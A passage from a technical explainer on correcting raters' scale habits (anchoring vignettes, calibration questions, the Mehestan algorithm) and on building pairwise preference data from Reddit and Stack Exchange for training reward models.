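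Correcting for individual rating habits does not change any one person's ranking of answers, but it can change the ranking a developer gets by averaging scores from different raters. Stretching a rater's scores changes how much influence they have on the average, and answers rated by different people receive different shifts.

### Raters who lose from pooling

PEBS predicted less accurately than the shared line for 392 of the 1,394 PRISM raters (28.1%). Raj interprets this as a drawback of shrinkage, which pulls people with few ratings towards the average and can misrepresent someone who really is unusual. If underrepresented groups supply fewer ratings, their members would be pulled hardest, so Raj recommends checking the results for minority raters.

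The concern is reasonable, but the 28.1% figure doesn't measure it. The shared line is roughly what raters would get if the method pulled them all the way to the average. An unusual rater should therefore do better with PEBS than with the shared line, even if the method pulls too hard. The earlier example with τ² = 1 and four ratings shows who gains and who loses:

| Group's true shift from the average | Expected squared error, shared value | Partial pooling | Own average |
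|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |

The ordinary group's estimate gets worse when it moves away from the shared value, because the group's few ratings make it look more unusual than it is. The unusual group's estimate is much better than the shared value but slightly worse than the group's own average. For unusual raters, the more relevant figure is the 22.7% for whom PEBS did not beat a line fitted separately to each rater. In both figures, PEBS will have done worse for some raters by chance, because each rater's error is measured on a limited number of hidden ratings.

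Demographic averages seem to be a poor substitute for individual estimates. Raj compared the fitted shifts and stretches with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and shift remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation in shift. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits, without interactions, explained about 2.3% of the total variation in harm ratings, though much of that total came from differences between prompts, which raters' traits cannot explain.

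This result means that a developer who knows a PRISM rater's region and age still knows very little about how that person uses the scale. It is compatible with the large differences between countries in Ipsos's surveys, because Raj tested regions, which can combine countries with opposite habits, and PRISM's participants were all English speakers from one recruitment platform.

### What the differences in stretch consist of

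Raj attributes the variation in stretches on PRISM mostly to values, based on a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6 (interval 13.8 to 17.5). This ratio compares differences between raters with the noise in their ratings. The paper leaves the details of the calculation to its accompanying code and reports no such ratio for the harm ratings or the subreddits.

A high ratio in Raj's comparison shows that the differences are too large to be mostly random error, but not that they are differences in values, because a stable rating habit would also produce a high ratio. For example, someone who always keeps the slider near the middle will have a low stretch in every sample of their ratings.

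The way PEBS estimates stretch makes it especially hard to separate a rater's habits from disagreement with the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores three answers −1, 0 and 1. One rater gives them 45, 50 and 55, agreeing with the reward model's order but using little of the scale. Another gives them 45, 90 and 55, using much more of the scale and strongly preferring the middle answer. The best-fitting line has a stretch of 5 for both, though this low number reflects a habit in the first case and a disagreement in the second. The second rater's scores lie much farther from the line, which could help to tell the cases apart, but PEBS uses a single noise variance for everyone and treats those distances as error.

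A consistent difference could also come from how raters interpret the task, such as what they think "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest personalizing the system if people's values differ, but rewriting the instructions if their interpretations differ. PRISM participants decided for themselves what a perfect answer was, so their interpretations probably differed.

Kirk and colleagues found independent evidence that PRISM's participants disagree about content. When different people sent nearly identical messages, such as "Does God exist?", their preferences still varied. Some of the variation in stretch may well reflect this disagreement, but neither paper measures how much.

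## Using shared reference items to separate habit from opinion

Scores alone don't show whether groups differ in opinion or in rating habits, so researchers use reference items that they assume every group approves of equally. If that assumption holds, any difference in the scores for these items must come from rating habits or noise.

In the working equation, communities A and B each have their own shift and stretch, but their approval of a reference item, q, is the same. Solving A's equation for q and substituting the result into B's gives a rule for converting A's scores to B's scale:

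score on B's scale = t + k × A's score

Here k is B's stretch divided by A's, and t is B's shift minus k times A's shift. Without noise, two reference items with different scores are enough to find k and t, even if q is unknown.

Answers X and Y cannot be reference items for A and B. A prefers X and B prefers Y, and no habit with a positive stretch can reverse an order. But suppose both communities also rate two reference answers, and A scores them 9 and 7. The table shows what follows from two possible pairs of scores from B:

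| | B scores them 7 and 3 | B scores them 8 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rule | 2 × A's score − 11 | A's score − 1 |
| Answer X, average on B's scale | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Answer Y, average on B's scale | 5.25 | 6.5 |
| Answer P, converted from A | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Answer Q, from B | 7.0 | 7.0 |

If B scores the reference answers 7 and 3, X beats Y and Q beats P, as they did with z-scores. A's mean and standard deviation become 5 and 2 on B's scale, the same as B's own, so the assumption behind z-scores was correct. If B instead scores them 8 and 6, both results reverse. A's mean becomes 7, which means A's members really like their answers more than B's members like theirs.

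### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers developed reference items for questions that people answer about their own lives. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on why such answers can mislead. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, but its people report the most illness. Bihar has poor medical facilities and low longevity, and its people report some of the least.

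King and colleagues ask people to rate themselves and then, on the same scale, several invented characters described in short anchoring vignettes. One set is about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, rated from 1 ("No say at all") to 5 ("Unlimited say"). All the characters lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. Jane's preferred party has made the same promise but is certain to lose. Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence.

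The simplest correction replaces a person's self-rating with its position among the same person's ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven positions. A self-rating below the lowest vignette becomes 1, one level with it becomes 2, one between the lowest and the middle vignette becomes 3, and so on up to 7 for a self-rating above them all. Two imaginary respondents show the effect:

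| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Self | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Ben rates himself higher than Ana rates herself, but he thinks he has only as much say as Jane, while Ana thinks she has more say than Jane. The correction therefore places Ana above Ben.

Like percentiles, this recoding works for any habit that preserves the order of a person's ratings, but it doesn't assume that everyone received equally good items, because everyone rates the same vignettes. The result is coarse because everyone who rates themselves above Alison gets a 7. Someone who gives two vignettes the same rating, or reverses their expected order, may fit several positions. King and colleagues also offer a statistical model, which reduces the cost of collecting the data.

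The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. It fails if people who feel inferior to the characters demand more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence means everyone understands a vignette's situation the same way, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think the question is about influence through elections and others think it is about personal connections.

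The economist Angus Deaton doubts vignette equivalence. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) summarize the objection in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. People whose lives differ from a character's may be unable to imagine that character's situation fully, so different readers rate different situations. Readers may also differ in empathy, or fill in missing details based on their own circumstances.

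Suppose a contented group imagines pleasant details in every vignette and so approves of each one by an extra amount d. In the working equation, this raises the group's vignette scores by b·d, which the researcher mistakes for a more generous shift. The correction then subtracts b·d from the group's ratings of their own lives, so the corrected ratings understate how content they are. Adding more vignettes does not help if readers embellish all of them in the same way.

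Benjamin and colleagues have some evidence that people fill in a vignette's missing details from their own lives, whether or not they are told to. In one survey, they told participants to imagine that everything the vignette did not mention was the same as in their own life. In another, they asked participants to rate situations in other people's lives. The vignette ratings correlated about equally with participants' ratings of their own well-being in both surveys.

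### Calibration questions

To reduce this problem, Benjamin and colleagues added questions that leave little room for interpretation, such as "How dark is this circle?" They use the term "calibration question" for any question designed to have the same true answer for everyone. Their main survey had 18, in sets of three with low, medium and high levels of the same property. Nine were visual and asked about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of a region on a fictional continent. The other nine were vignettes on relatively concrete subjects, such as the ability to remember things.

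Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, which they also used for 33 questions about their own well-being. In 2022, the researchers recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Of the 5,970 people who finished, the researchers analyzed 3,358 who had passed quality checks and answered the demographic questions.

They estimated each person's rating habits in three steps:

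1. Average everyone's ratings of each calibration question, and treat this average as the question's value on a common scale.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts one person's 18 ratings from the 18 averages. The slope is the person's stretch.
3. Measure the person's shift near the middle of the observed ratings instead of at zero, so that it is uncorrelated with the stretch. The best point was about 60.

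The model for a person's rating is then

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (common value − 60) + noise

Someone with a shift of 5 and a stretch of 0.5 would rate an item with a common value of 80 at 75, and an item with a common value of 40 at 55.

Habits varied widely. Shifts had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95% of people had a stretch between about 0.4 and 1.6. Demographics explained only 7% of the variance in shift and 14% in stretch, so most of the variation was within demographic groups, as Raj also found on PRISM.

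Even 18 questions could not measure one person's habits precisely. The average standard error was 4.1 points for shift and 0.27 for stretch. With those errors, partial pooling would keep roughly four-fifths of a person's estimated departure from the average shift but only about half of their departure from the average stretch. Correcting an individual's score also means dividing by the estimated stretch, which gives absurd results when the estimate is near zero. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct statistics for the whole sample, such as averages and correlations, rather than individual scores.

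### How far a habit carries over

Knowing how a person rates circles helps correct their other ratings only if they use the scale the same way for both. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues gave 701 people 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all topics, and the rest was specific to individual topics. When they used only vignettes about people's lives, the common share rose to about three-quarters. People may use the scale more consistently across similar topics, or they may have projected their own lives onto all the vignettes.

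In the main survey, people who gave higher ratings to the visual questions also rated their own well-being higher, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for vignettes. A weak correlation is expected even if habits carry over perfectly, because people's actual well-being differs. The stronger correlation with vignettes could again reflect either better calibration or the bias that Deaton describes.

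Habits also change over time. When 2,472 participants answered the 18 questions again after a median of seven weeks, about 55% of the variance in shift and 89% of the variance in stretch was persistent. The spread of a person's ratings is therefore fairly stable, but a measurement of how high they rate is partly out of date within weeks. Temporary changes largely cancel out in a big community's average if they are unrelated across people, but a change that affects everyone, such as a new rating policy, does not.

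### Which well-being results changed

The correction changed some conclusions considerably and left others unchanged. The table gives examples on the 0-to-100 scale. The rows for marriage, unemployment and religious attendance show differences in well-being after allowing for other characteristics.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction | 65.9 | 66.9 |
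| Average freedom from anxiety | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Life satisfaction, married | +9.7 | +8.9 |
| Life satisfaction, unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 |
| Freedom from anxiety, married | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| Freedom from anxiety, each step up in religious attendance | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Variance of life satisfaction | 662 | 274 |

The differences in life satisfaction barely changed, while some of the differences in anxiety shrank by a third or a half. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to the average level of the answers. Demographic groups used the scale similarly for calibration questions that averaged about 70, close to the average for life satisfaction, but used it differently for questions that averaged about 55, close to the average for anxiety. A developer who measured two communities' rating habits only on excellent answers could therefore miss a large difference in how they score mediocre ones.

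The variance of life satisfaction fell by more than half, but adjusting for rating habits accounted for only about a fifth of the reduction. The rest came from removing an estimate of the random error in people's answers.

The researchers also checked their method against facts by having participants rate how tall they were on the slider and separately report their height in feet and inches. If the slider ratings matched the reported heights perfectly, the coefficient linking the two would be 1. It rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the correction, and from 0.40 to 0.91 in a similar test for weight. Some of this improvement is not evidence about rating habits, because the corrected calculation divides by a spread that excludes random error, and that alone raises the coefficient.

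### Kaiser's assumptions and the revised study

The economist Caspar Kaiser reviewed the study. Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity*, lists four assumptions behind it:

- One person's use of the scale converts to another's through a shift and a positive stretch.
- Everyone perceives the calibration questions in the same way.
- The same conversion holds for all questions, including the ones that researchers want to correct.
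- Errors are independent.

The data support the first assumption reasonably well, since the relationship between different groups' ratings was close to a straight line. The second and third are hard to satisfy together. People are more likely to agree about a circle than about an imaginary life, but they may rate circles differently from how they rate their lives. Vignettes about life satisfaction would match the question better but leave more room for different interpretations.

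Kaiser suggests repeating the analysis with different subsets of the calibration questions. If the results hardly change, people probably perceive the questions in much the same way. This check would not detect a bias that all the questions share. Kaiser also asks whether the results hold across cultures and in traditional surveys, since the participants were all American online workers.

A revised version of the study uses a better sample of about 10,000 people from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel. The researchers surveyed them with three vignettes and three visual questions, according to a description they gave in March 2026. That description is recorded in the *Workshop Summary* (2026) from The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public reviews of research.

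In the new data, the correction has a much larger effect on the price economists put on unemployment, which they calculate by dividing its effect on life satisfaction by the effect of income. Ori Heffetz, one of the researchers, said the correction did not change the direction of either effect but could change this price by a factor of five. In the 2023 results, the same ratio rose only from about 1.6 to 1.8. Kaiser had called the effects on coefficients in the earlier version modest, and good news for the field if this held broadly. The newer result suggests it doesn't always hold, at least when a conclusion depends on the ratio of two effects.

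The need for extra questions is another obstacle. In a 2025 review for The Unjournal, Alberto Prati questioned how well the correction works with only two or three calibration questions, which is all that many surveys have room for. Prati suspects that the burden of extra questions is one reason anchoring vignettes have not become widely used in 20 years.

### Items that raters already share

Reference items can be real rather than invented. King and colleagues describe a 1977 method by Aldrich and McKelvey in which voters place the same political candidates on an issue scale. The method assumes that each candidate has one real position, which every voter reports with a personal shift and stretch. This assumption is weaker when a candidate manages to be "all things to all people", because voters differ in what they think the candidate stands for.

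Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, apply a similar idea to any items that raters have in common. Their algorithm, Mehestan, is for cases in which each voter scores only a few of many items and some voters may be malicious. It has four steps:

1. Rescale each voter's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
2. Estimate each voter's stretch. For every pair of items that voters n and m both scored, and to which each gave two different scores, divide the gap between m's scores by the gap between n's, ignoring the signs. The average ratio is m's proposal for how much to stretch n's scores. A robust average of the proposals from all comparable voters gives n's final stretch.
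3. Estimate each voter's shift. After stretching, find the average difference between m's and n's scores on the items they share. This is m's proposal for how far to move n's scores, and a robust average again combines the proposals.
4. Apply the stretch and shift to each voter's scores, then combine the results for each item with a regularized median.

An example from the paper shows how shared items help. Four items have true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score only the first three, and the other half only the last three, on a different scale:

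| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half the voters, original scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | no rating |
| The other half, original scores | no rating | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Half the voters, after step 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | no rating |
| The other half, after step 1 | no rating | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Half the voters, after step 3 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | no rating |
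| The other half, after step 3 | no rating | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

After step 1, the two halves still have different scores for items 2 and 3 because each half's scale depends on the items it saw. The gap between these two shared items is 0.67 for every voter, so the scores don't need stretching. The first half's scores for both items are 0.33 higher than the second half's. Averaging the proposals from all voters lowers the first half's scores by half that difference and raises the second half's by the same amount. The halves then agree, and the gaps between the four items are in the correct proportions of 1 to 2 to 1. If the algorithm had averaged the scores right after step 1, the middle gap would have been four times as large as the others instead of twice as large.

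The regularized median limits what a malicious voter can do. For each item, it picks the number z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + sum of |z − voter's score|

Without the first term, this would be an ordinary median. The first term pulls the result toward zero, so moving it far from zero takes many voters. A single voter can move the result by at most L. The robust average in steps 2 and 3 starts from such a median and limits how far any proposal can lie from it. The limit widens as the number of voters grows, so with enough voters the result is an ordinary average.

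### What Mehestan guarantees

Allouah and colleagues prove two properties, with the limits inside each step set to L/7. One is that removing any voter changes each item's final score by at most L. The other is that Mehestan recovers the true scores, up to one shift and stretch for the whole list, if three conditions hold. All voters must have the same opinions and differ only in shift and stretch. Every two voters must share at least two items to which each of them gave different scores. And each item must have more than N₀ voters, where

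N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)²

In the example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L = 0.1 the formula requires more than 1,280 voters per item. The researchers also prove that, under broad conditions, no method that rescales each voter separately can guarantee this recovery.

Their simulations suggest that Mehestan often needs far fewer voters than the formula requires. They used 150 voters and 300 items. To make the missing scores uneven, they removed scores for the best items from half the voters and scores for the worst items from the other half. Mehestan recovered the true scores well when voters had scored enough items. When voters had scored very few, it did worse than rescaling each voter's scores to the range from 0 to 1 and taking medians, because there were too few comparable voters to estimate the adjustments. Setting L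 to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly with honest voters and protected much better against malicious ones than having no limit.

If two communities share no items, Mehestan cannot put their ratings on a common scale. A voter who can't be compared with anyone keeps a stretch of 1 and a shift of 0, so only the first step has an effect, and the expert forum from the earlier example would again get the same scores as the other forum. One shared item allows an estimate of the relative shift, but estimating the stretch takes at least two.

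The guarantee also doesn't cover real disagreement. Suppose community A prefers X and community B prefers Y. Each counts as one voter, they share only these two items, and L is large enough not to restrict them. Mehestan compares the sizes of their rating gaps without the signs, so it makes A's preference exactly as strong as B's. The two cancel, and X and Y get the same final score. If B's members care more about the choice, the algorithm has removed that difference. It would also treat a community that dislikes the shared items as a harsh rater.

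Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to say which deserves wider recommendation, uses a modified version of Mehestan. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which has run on the platform since September 2023. Users compare two videos on a scale from −10 to 10, and a generalized Bradley-Terry model turns each user's comparisons into scores. The system skips Mehestan's first step because comparisons already limit differences in how much users stretch their scores.

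Most users have compared too few videos for the original method to work well, and comparing every pair of users would be too slow for Tournesol's small server. Hoang and colleagues therefore let up to 100 users set the common scale, choosing those who have compared the most videos among users with a sufficient trust score. The system adjusts everyone else's scores to match theirs. This gives newcomers more videos in common with the users they are compared to, but it makes the most active users the standard. If their tastes differ from other people's, the estimated shifts and stretches will include some of that difference.

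### Four corrections in 64 countries

Different corrections can give different results on the same data. *An Examination of Different Scale Usage Correction Procedures* (He, Chung and Van De Vijver, 2020) compared four corrections using questionnaires from 64 countries in the 2012 round of PISA, an international study of school students. Two of them, anchoring vignettes and overclaiming, relied on extra questions. Overclaiming checks whether students claim to know concepts that don't exist. The other two, ipsatization and a correction for extreme responding, used only the ordinary answers. Ipsatization compares each answer with the same person's other answers.

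The correction changed average scores and the relationships between variables, but not the psychological meaning of the scales. It had the least effect on girls who had never repeated a grade and on students who did well in mathematics. A researcher's choice of method therefore affects some students' results more than others'.

The disagreement between these corrections doesn't show which one is right. Vignettes measure how students apply a scale to other people, overclaiming questions measure exaggeration, and ipsatization removes a student's overall level, whatever its cause. Results that hold under several corrections are safer, but those corrections can share the same mistake.

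### What a reference set for AI feedback would need

These studies suggest that a set of reference answers for calibrating communities of raters needs at least two answers of different quality, and preferably some at every level from bad to excellent, because groups may agree at one level and diverge at another. They also suggest that the answers should resemble the ones whose ratings need calibration, since much of how people use a rating scale is specific to the subject, and that each answer should come with enough information about who is asking and why, so that raters don't have to guess.

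Raters should score the reference answers on the same form as everything else, in random order, and without knowing which answers are references. Raters who recognize a test may score it more carefully than their ordinary work. The developer should also repeat the measurement, because rating shifts change within weeks and standards can drift over years.

Calibrating a community takes fewer questions per person than calibrating an individual. If variation and error are as large as Benjamin and colleagues estimated, 100 people who each rate two reference items near the middle of the scale would be enough to estimate the community's average shift with a standard error of about 1.5 points out of 100. Having them rate 18 items each would reduce the standard error to about 0.9, but so would having about 270 people rate two items each. Using only two items is still risky, because a community may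 have an unusual opinion of one of them.

The hardest requirement to meet is that all communities agree on how good each reference answer is. One check is whether they all rank the answers in the same order, since two groups that rank them differently disagree about more than how to use the scale. This check doesn't detect every difference in opinion, because a group that likes all the reference answers more than other groups do could still rank them in the same order.

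The safest reference items are answers with a verifiable fault, such as a wrong sum or an invented quotation. Even then, one community may consider an error trivial while another considers it disqualifying. Habits measured on factual answers may also not carry over to moral or political ones, just as the national differences Ipsos found in customer satisfaction did not carry over to questions about society.

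The PluriHarms raters all scored the same prompts, but they may really disagree about how harmful a prompt is, so the shared prompts are not automatically reference items. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* uses human grades as the standard for its AI graders' reference examples. Calibrating communities of people is harder because their own grades need correcting and there is no outside grade to compare them with.

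## Comparing items only within one community

Reference items help only if every community agrees on how good the items are. Most AI datasets built from public votes avoid this problem by never comparing scores from different communities. The developer takes two replies to the same post and records only which one has the higher score.

### What cancels within a pair

Subtracting the scores of two replies from one community cancels the shift, as in the earlier comparison of X and Y, and leaves the stretch times the difference in approval. Recording only which reply scored higher also removes the stretch, because a positive stretch cannot change the order. Like converting scores to percentiles, this removes any other rating habit that keeps better-liked replies ahead. If the two replies had the same audience, the effect of audience size cancels too.

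For communities A and B, this leaves one label for X over Y and one for Y over X. P and Q never form a pair.

Pairing also avoids the mistake that centering makes when one forum receives better answers, because it involves no comparison between forums at all.

Comparing two replies within one community does not cancel factors that affect them differently, including exposure, herding and chance. Audience size can still affect the comparison, because chance matters more when fewer people vote. Suppose 2.1% of readers upvote one reply and 2.0% upvote another. If each reply has 100,000 readers who vote independently, the expected votes are 2,100 and 2,000, and the first reply gets more votes about 94% of the time. If each has 1,000 readers, the expected votes are 21 and 20, and the first gets more votes only about 57% of the time, leaving ties aside. Over many such pairs, a reward model would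 learn a strong preference from the large forum and almost none from the small one, even though readers in both forums hold the same opinions.

### Keeping a pair only if the later comment wins

Stanford's dataset deals with unequal exposure by keeping a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score. If the later comment had a smaller audience and still got more votes, its approval rate must have been higher. One line of the documentation reverses the order, but the data field for the time difference confirms that the later comment has the higher score.

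This reasoning fails when the later comment had the larger audience, which can happen on Reddit because a few lucky early votes move a comment up the page. The dataset's creators also warn that voters can see the current score, so the labels may differ from what people would choose independently.

The rule may add a bias of its own. Suppose a post receives three comments:

| Comment | Posted after | Score |
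|---|---|---|
| First | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Second | 20 minutes | 20 |
| Third | 2 hours | 30 |

Only one pair qualifies, with the third comment preferred to the second. The first comment has the highest score but appears in no pair, because it could be ahead only because it was posted earlier. In any thread, the first comment can appear in the data only as the rejected comment, and the last only as the preferred one. If late comments tend to be longer, or to build on what others wrote, a reward model can learn to favor those features whether or not readers do. The size of this bias depends on how much late comments differ from early ones.

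The rule can also discard a lot of data. On Stack Exchange's mathematics site, it would remove about two-thirds of the pairs that Spangher and colleagues examined, including some in which the earlier answer must really have been better.

### Training with the community's name

Pairs from different communities can contradict each other, as A's and B's do for X and Y. A reward model that isn't given each pair's source can only fit a compromise between them. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested a simple remedy, putting the subreddit's name before the question during training.

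The ComPRed dataset has about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. It draws on communities that discuss similar subjects but have different values or norms. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, unlike r/history. Each pair follows Stanford's timing rule, the winner has at least twice the loser's votes, and each thread contributes at most five pairs.

They first trained reward models with and without the subreddit names. They then trained language models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They call the version of DPO that includes the subreddit ComPO. GPT-4 judged which of two generated answers would get more upvotes in the given subreddit.

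| Subject | Reward model accuracy, no name | Reward model accuracy, with name | ComPO's win rate against DPO without names | Win rate of a random name against the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

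Subreddit names improved the reward models' accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the models could predict votes almost as well without them. The question itself often reveals the subreddit. Kumar and colleagues found that ComPO's advantage was smaller when a classifier could easily guess the subreddit from the question.

The effect on generated answers was larger. A wrong subreddit name made them worse in every subject, even though the researchers drew it from subreddits on the same subject. The models had therefore learned something specific to each community. The answers worsened most in politics, where one would expect values to differ most.

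Human judges also preferred ComPO's answers, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. But the judges were guessing what a community would upvote, and 42% did not use the subreddit they judged even occasionally. They also flagged 18.8% of the ordinary model's answers as garbled or repetitive, compared with 14.2% of ComPO's, which may explain part of the gap.

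ComPO still treats each subreddit as having one set of preferences, because Reddit doesn't publish who cast each vote. The researchers warn that training a model to please one community could reinforce its stereotypes and exclude members who disagree with the majority.

### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues pooled many more pairs without labeling their source. They counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote. They had no timing rule, so any advantage from being posted earlier remains in the labels.

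The choice of forum mattered even though pairing removes many differences in rating habits. The researchers trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested it on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. The model predicted 62.8% of the choices after training on Stack Exchange, 60.2% after Quora and 55.1% after Reddit. For the full experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on Stack Exchange alone.

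| Type of test | Task | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot planted errors and off-topic or incomplete answers | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, coding and other subjects | Consistent improvement only in the largest model |
| Subjective | Match the choices of Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's trained raters or GPT-4 | No improvement, and sometimes a decline |

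Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Early in training, the model predicted 82% of votes correctly when the preferred reply was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more training, accuracy rose when the shorter reply was preferred and stayed roughly constant otherwise. The model had come to rely less on length, but some of the judges it had to match still favored long answers. Adjusting for length and formatting made the largest model look better than the medium-sized one on subjective tests, but more training still did not help.

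The researchers suspect that Stack Exchange users' preferences conflict with the test raters' in other ways too. If so, more pairs from the same sites would give a more precise estimate of what those sites' users like, but this would be of limited use for predicting what other people like. Noisy test labels may also hide some improvement.

The forum pairs helped as a first stage of training. When the researchers trained the largest model further on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, it predicted 66.7% of Chatbot Arena choices, compared with 64.8% without the forum stage, with both figures adjusted for style. The model therefore seems to learn something general about good answers from forum pairs, which further training on a smaller sample from paid raters can build on.

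### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities have no usable votes, or discuss subjects so sensitive that asking members to rate answers could do harm. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) infer preferences from a community's existing replies. They assume that moderation and attention filter out unsuitable replies over time, so a reply that resembles many surviving ones is probably acceptable.

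The method has four steps:

1. Convert every post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For a new question, find the most similar earlier posts. The main test used 150.
3. Score each candidate reply by its density, which is its average closeness to the replies that those posts received. Nearby replies count far more than distant ones.
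4. Treat the denser of two candidates as the winner, and train a language model on these artificial pairs with DPO.

The researchers checked the density scores against the votes in seven of the Stanford dataset's subreddits. Density agreed with the votes for 57 to 72% of pairs, compared with 65 to 80% for a reward model trained on vote labels. Density did best in r/AskHistorians, at 72% compared with the reward model's 74%, and worst in the cooking forum, at 57% compared with 72%. Comparing replies with a random sample from the whole forum worked less well in every subreddit, which suggests that what counts as a good reply depends heavily on the question.

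This test depended on votes even though it did not use the vote labels, because the Stanford dataset contains only comments with more upvotes than downvotes. The reference pool included both winning and losing comments, so density measured how typical a reply was among comments that had passed this filter. Gerard and Volkova list upvotes, likes, replies and reposts among the signs of acceptance in the communities where they later applied the method.

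Those communities were eating disorder support groups on several platforms and groups on VK, a Russian social network, that documented a conflict. Language models used as judges chose the method's answers in 54 to 58% of comparisons with a model trained only to imitate the community's text. The judges' rankings correlated strongly with those of human experts on a sample of 200 examples.

The method doesn't interpret scores, so a community's generosity or use of a scale doesn't directly affect it. However, it treats what is common as what people want. An unusual but excellent answer gets a low density, and frequent posters shape the result more than members who only read. The method also trains toward harmful norms that a community tolerates, which is a serious concern in a forum about eating disorders. Gerard and Volkova advise against using it as a general alignment technique and consider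 human supervision necessary for small, polarized or fast-changing communities.

### What a winner's label leaves out

A pair shows which reply won but not by how much. Some datasets use the vote gap to estimate strength of preference. Stanford's team trained a model on the cooking forum's pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with at most five pairs per post. This gave higher accuracy on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, although the test doesn't separate the effects of the two restrictions.

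Wang and colleagues found less benefit from wide vote gaps. Models trained on pairs that differed by one or two votes predicted 63.1% of Chatbot Arena choices, while models trained on gaps of 11 or more predicted 62.5%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the models trained on wide gaps scored 85.2%, compared with 79.9% for those trained on narrow gaps. A wide vote gap may reflect a large audience rather than a strong preference.

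Pairs also discard information about how good the replies to a question are overall. Both replies in a pair answer the same question, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for that question doesn't change the difference between their scores, and the constant can vary from question to question. The data therefore don't show whether a thread's winner was excellent or only the least bad reply. A developer who wants a model to decline when it has no good answer can't use such pairs to set the score below which it should decline.

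Adding the community's name doesn't make up for the lack of comparisons between A and B. All of A's scores can shift up or down relative to B's without changing how well the model fits any pair. A neural network will still give P and Q scores that look comparable, because it applies what it learned from one text to similar ones. But that comparison reflects how the network generalizes, since nobody in either community ever chose between P and Q.

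### How large forums dominate the pairs

Training adds up a penalty over all pairs, so a community's influence grows with the number of pairs it supplies. In the Stanford dataset, r/AskEngineers has 62,888 pairs, about 16% of the total, while r/AskSocialScience has 3,041, or less than 1%. ComPRed has 113,874 training pairs from r/childfree and 53 from r/transsupport. Most of WorldPM's data comes from Stack Exchange's programming and mathematics sites, and more than 170 smaller sections each contribute relatively little. *SHP-2*, a successor to the Stanford dataset from Stanford NLP, includes Stack Exchange as well as Reddit and has more than a million examples.

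Busy threads increase the imbalance. A thread with n comments contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five comments make 10 pairs and 50 comments make 1,225. Limiting the pairs per thread, as Kumar and colleagues did, removes this effect, but forums with more threads still supply most of the pairs.

The Bradley-Terry model then turns the number of pairs into an apparent strength of preference. Suppose a reward model is trained, without community labels, on 90 pairs in which community A prefers X to Y and 10 in which community B prefers Y to X. The best fit gives X a 90% chance of winning, which requires X's reward to exceed Y's by log(90/10) ≈ 2.2. If B supplied 90 pairs and A supplied 10, Y would lead by 2.2 instead, even though neither community's opinion had changed. A developer can cap or reweight large groups, but must then decide how much each group should count.

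### When many mild preferences outvote fewer strong ones

Giving every user the same number of comparisons would not solve the problem of lost intensity. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer a to answer b by 2 units of utility, a measure of how much they value each answer. The other 40% prefer b by 4 units. On average, b is better by

0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 units

If each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, members of the first group pick a 88.1% of the time and members of the second pick it 1.8% of the time. Overall, a wins

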